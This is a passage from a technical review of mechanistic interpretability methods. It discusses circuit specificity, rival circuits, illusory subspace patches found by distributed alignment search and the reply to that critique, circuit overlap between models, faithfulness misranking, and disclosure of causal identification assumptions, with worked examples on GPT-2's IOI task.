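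Li and Subramani partly addressed the overlap by separating the components that two circuits share from those that belong to only one. They used stricter circuits, containing only components that appear in every example. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually damaged the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks. So a circuit at this level can contain a task-specific part, and finding it requires a comparison with other tasks.

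If a circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, a random control set drawn from the rest of the model can't have the same number, because none are left. Either the control sets contained fewer MLP blocks or the researchers drew them differently from how they describe. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads. The specificity gaps are unaffected because they don't use the control. A matched control is possible only if enough similar components remain outside the circuit.

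IOI is an exception among the finer-grained circuits, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined IOI more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features as units. Ablating the 256 features that most IOI examples share again left accuracy unchanged, at 100%. But ablating each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

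This concern also applies to patch-effect graphs, which summarise what many prompts from the same templates have in common. A stable graph could describe the template rather than the mechanism that chooses between Alice and Bob. The graphs' nodes are also a problem, because ablating the residual stream at the final token removes everything the model has computed there, whatever the task. A circuit of such nodes is therefore unlikely to be specific to one task.

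Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri already have slices from three task families, which is enough for a small test with attention heads as nodes. The test would be to select the heads with the strongest edges for IOI, induction and greater-than, ablate each set in turn, and measure accuracy on all three tasks with templates not used for selection. If the circuits are task-specific, ablating each set would reduce accuracy most on its own task, and by more than ablating random heads from the same layers.

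## Rival circuits and the assumptions behind a causal claim

More than one circuit can be sufficient, necessary and specific to the same task. Suppose a model favours John over Mary by 3 logits without the contribution of three attention heads, and each head adds 2 logits to Mary. With all three heads, Mary leads by 3. With any two she leads by 1, and with only one John leads by 1. If a researcher records only which name the model picks, all three possible pairs of heads pass the tests, because each pair is enough on its own, removing it changes the answer, and neither of its heads is superfluous. Yet each pair leaves out a head that the model uses.

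A finer measurement would help here, because ablating the missing head lowers Mary's lead from 3 logits to 1. But real models have many more than three alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites earlier work that enumerated every candidate explanation of some toy models and found that several circuits met the usual criteria at once.

### A patch that opens its own pathway

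The patches described so far replace the whole activation at a node. Researchers can also replace part of it. A direction v assigns a weight to each number in the activation, and the weighted sum p measures how far the activation extends along v. If v has length 1, patching along it from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) · v

Patching only the component along v leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. This is useful because a layer can represent many things at once, each along its own direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction automatically by adjusting v until the patch changes the model's output as intended.

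Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because its value is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

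We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally and ignores the third.

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Along this direction they differ only because of the first unit.
2. The patch removes the difference by adding 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Patching the third unit would also have given 5, but here that unit still has its old value of 1. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit passed it on to the output. Patching either of them alone would not have changed the output.

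The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name-copying heads a signal about the position of the repeated name. The MLP at layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. DAS still found a direction in its 3,072 hidden values that seemed to carry the signal. Patching along that direction lowered the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, where 100% would leave the names tied. Patching the MLP's whole hidden activation increased the difference by 8%.

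The MLP turns its 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation don't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in such dimensions and patched along the rest, the effect fell to 13.5%. Most of the effect had therefore depended on a part of the activation that cannot affect the output, like the first unit in the toy network. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is no evidence that the MLP learned anything about names.

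They expect the problem in most MLPs between two communicating components. In a test of factual recall, similar patches made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Patches of whole nodes, such as those of Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, are less prone to the problem because they insert an activation that the model produces for another prompt.

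### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for exposing them also rejects good explanations. Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which produces the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that patching along the second part alone, again from 5 into 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

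This figure depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect survives, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the result even worse. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction can affect a single output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. The test can't tell the two apart in the toy network either way, which supports the broader point of the reply. It could distinguish them more easily in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

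They also object that the effect in GPT-2 was too weak to need explaining. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they routinely see much higher success rates in their own work, such as about 85% in one study. They conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the position signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

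Makelov and colleagues also concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. The patch would then disrupt that cancellation rather than create a pathway. They consider this unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in one MLP after another. The two sides overlap, since Geiger is also an author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

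### Do two models share a circuit?

Rival circuits also complicate comparisons between models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next command in short proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A typical problem is to prove "p and q" given a proof of p and a proof of q. The proof rules are fixed and known, while names and irrelevant premises vary at random.

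The researchers compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Both have 1,024 attention heads. They extracted three kinds of graph from each model: a compact circuit that preserves the right answer, a wider graph that includes the components around it, and a graph pruned as far as a fixed loss budget allows. To measure overlap, they listed the ten highest-ranked items for each model and divided the number of items that appear on both lists by the number of distinct items across the two lists. If eight of the ten heads match, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

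| Items compared | Solved prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken in a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random baseline for groups of connections | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The first row is weak evidence that the models share a circuit, because many heads had equal scores and the program broke ties by going through the heads in order, which favours the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the two lists shared about one head in every two comparisons. A different scoring method that produced no ties gave an overlap of 0.006, about what two random sets of ten heads would have.

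For groups of connections, the overlap was not significantly above the random baseline, although it exceeded the baseline on solved prompts at the other levels of sparsity. High overlap can be just as uninformative. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline for the sparse model was 0.75 to 0.77.

The averages in the table pool different tasks and kinds of graph, so they can't show how much the choice of graph matters. A separate result shows that the extraction settings matter. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of their pruned graphs, and the ranking changed when they tightened the loss budget from 0.08 to 0.04.

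Interventions gave a clearer result than circuit overlap. Some proofs combine several rules, and their circuits contain components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. So part of a circuit can be specific to a task even when the circuit has little in common with another model's.

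### Different circuits, same computation

The two models in that study have different weights, so they may work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only the tokens in the prompts. In their main task, copying, the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, an extraction method that repeatedly removes connections that have little effect on the output.

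The circuits differed between bands, and rarer tokens produced larger ones. A classifier could probably have identified the band from the size of the circuit alone, but further tests found no reliable sign that the bands involve different computations. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from prompts in one band could also replace those from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between circuits and computations "phantom specialization". A smaller study of subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

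To check that their procedure can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, it would usually have detected an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could have missed smaller advantages, as well as specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

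The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all of this. Suppose the circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to C. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connection from A to B, while source-level evaluation keeps every connection that leaves A. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit's good score may come largely from connections that the algorithm discarded.

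### Choosing between rival circuits

Faithfulness is the obvious criterion for choosing among several circuits. The most faithful circuit is the one whose output stays closest to the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this criterion picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by comparing output probabilities on 100 prompts, and counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness agrees with the model less often.

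For IOI, they started from the published circuit and replaced some of its components with others, from a single component up to 75% of them. The table shows the results for pairs of these altered circuits.

| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Misranked pairs | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 6.1% | 2.75 points |
| Average activations | 24.7% | 6.27 points |
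| Zeros | 19.5% | 14.99 points |

Misranking was more common among circuits that discovery algorithms produced. Across four algorithms and four tasks, including IOI, the rates ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to "context distortion", in which replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the unusual inputs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the full model, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed. They had chosen these 100 cases from the persistent misrankings, so the result is good evidence that distortion contributes, but not an estimate of how often it causes misrankings.

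The measure of agreement has limits too. It always replaces activations with ones from other prompts, so it is also subject to distortion, and faithfulness scores based on averages or zeros must predict performance under a different kind of replacement. Agreement and faithfulness can also differ harmlessly, since a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer. The average loss of 2.75 points for IOI is only about three prompts in 100, but the 15-point losses under zero replacement are harder to dismiss.

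### When do two circuits count as one mechanism?

Researchers disagree about what rival circuits imply. If someone claims that 26 particular heads perform IOI, and a different set of heads performs it equally well, one can reasonably say the claim has failed, because the evidence did not single out those 26. Sheng and Fu take a similar position, that preserving the behaviour does not determine the circuit.

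Others take the mechanism to be the algorithm, which different components could carry out. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery methods sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. Sheng and Fu themselves cite earlier work in which the algorithm and the types of component persisted over training and across model sizes, while the individual heads changed.

The appropriate view depends partly on the intended use. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting heads needs to know every set of components that can produce it. Knowing the algorithm may be enough to predict errors. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating the right name would mislead GPT-2, which required only the rule about repeated names.

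The second view needs its own evidence, however, because without it researchers could interpret any failed comparison as the same mechanism in a different form. The transfer tests and the positive control provide that evidence for the copying task, where the circuits also shared a core, so they differed less than they appeared to. Two separately trained models whose circuits barely overlap would need similar tests before anyone could say that they share a mechanism.

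### Naming the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose adopting a practice from economics. Economists expect a paper to state its identification assumptions, which are the assumptions needed to interpret a result as a causal effect. For example, if people who attend a training course later earn more than people who don't, the difference is the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without it.

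Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for establishing it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They list three assumptions for activation patching, and each has a known counterexample or warning sign.

| Assumption | What it requires | Reason for doubt |
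|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chosen components account for all causal pathways | The IOI circuit failed the hardest test of completeness |
| No dormant pathways | The patch does not activate a route that is normally unused | The direction that DAS found in the MLP at layer 8 |
| Adequate metric | The output score reflects the property of interest | Faithfulness can favour the circuit that agrees less often with the model |

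A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these assumptions. It measures what happened under an intervention, and the assumptions are needed to explain why the result supports one mechanism rather than another.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers to show that such statements are omitted. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so these counts can't be generalised to the field.

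At least one of the codes is also debatable. The audit records no test that could have falsified the claims of Wang and colleagues, but their completeness criterion tests the first assumption in the table.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Again they found no dedicated section, but an abstract would rarely reveal one, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that the audit is not a full-text review. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). Lin and Liu see this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rule may also have been unclear, or the abstracts too short to apply it.

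The proposal doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal conclusion rests on its assumptions whether or not most papers state them. The requirement to stress-test at least one assumption is probably the most valuable part, since researchers could easily copy a standard list without checking anything on it.

### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The table applies the levels to a patching study.

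| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier recognises the slice from the graph | The graph contains information about the slice | The edges produce the behaviour |
| Intervention | Ablating a circuit changes the output | These components affect the output on the tested prompts | This is the only circuit, or it works the same way on new kinds of prompt |
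| Counterfactual | For one prompt, a specific change would have altered the answer | The change matters for that prompt | The change matters for other prompts |

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the level of intervention and describe its result as "not yet a unique localisation".

They use the term equivalence class for the set of explanations that researchers cannot tell apart with the available experiments. For example, magnetised and unmagnetised iron filings look and weigh the same, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart. The three pairs of heads at the start of this section are also indistinguishable if the researcher records only the model's answer, but measuring the logits shows that each pair is incomplete.

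Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about a specific activation, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change. Their concern is more convincing for claims about concepts. To test whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful, the researcher first has to know which change in the activations corresponds to "harmful".

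### Stress-testing an assumption for IOI

The IOI circuit provides a worked example of the practice that Lin and Liu recommend. The claim is that GPT-2 small encodes the position of the repeated name along one direction of the residual stream at the final token after layer 8, and that the name-copying heads use this information. This is a causal claim at the level of intervention.

The strategy is to patch along that direction between two prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". Both should continue with "Mary", but their position signals differ, so inserting the signal from the other prompt should make GPT-2 favour "John".

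This test checks the assumption that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway. If the assumption holds, the effect should survive removing any part of the direction that the name-copying heads can't read. Makelov and colleagues ran the test on a direction that DAS found in the residual stream. They defined the readable part as what the three main name-copying heads can read, because later components can read every part of the residual stream. For the MLP at layer 8, the readable part is whatever can affect the MLP's output. The figures give the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. Above 100%, the model favours the wrong name on average.

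| What the patch replaces | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |

The residual-stream direction passes both tests, since it keeps about nine tenths of its effect without the unreadable part and patching the whole activation also works. The MLP direction fails both. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without DAS, the direction to which the attention of the name-copying heads is most sensitive. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

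The single direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, perhaps because DAS selected it to maximize its effect. The size of its effect may therefore overstate how much GPT-2 normally relies on it. If the direction had failed the test, one could still claim that patching along it changes GPT-2's answer, but not that GPT-2 uses it to find the right name. Passing the test is not evidence of completeness, because other directions or heads could carry the same signal.
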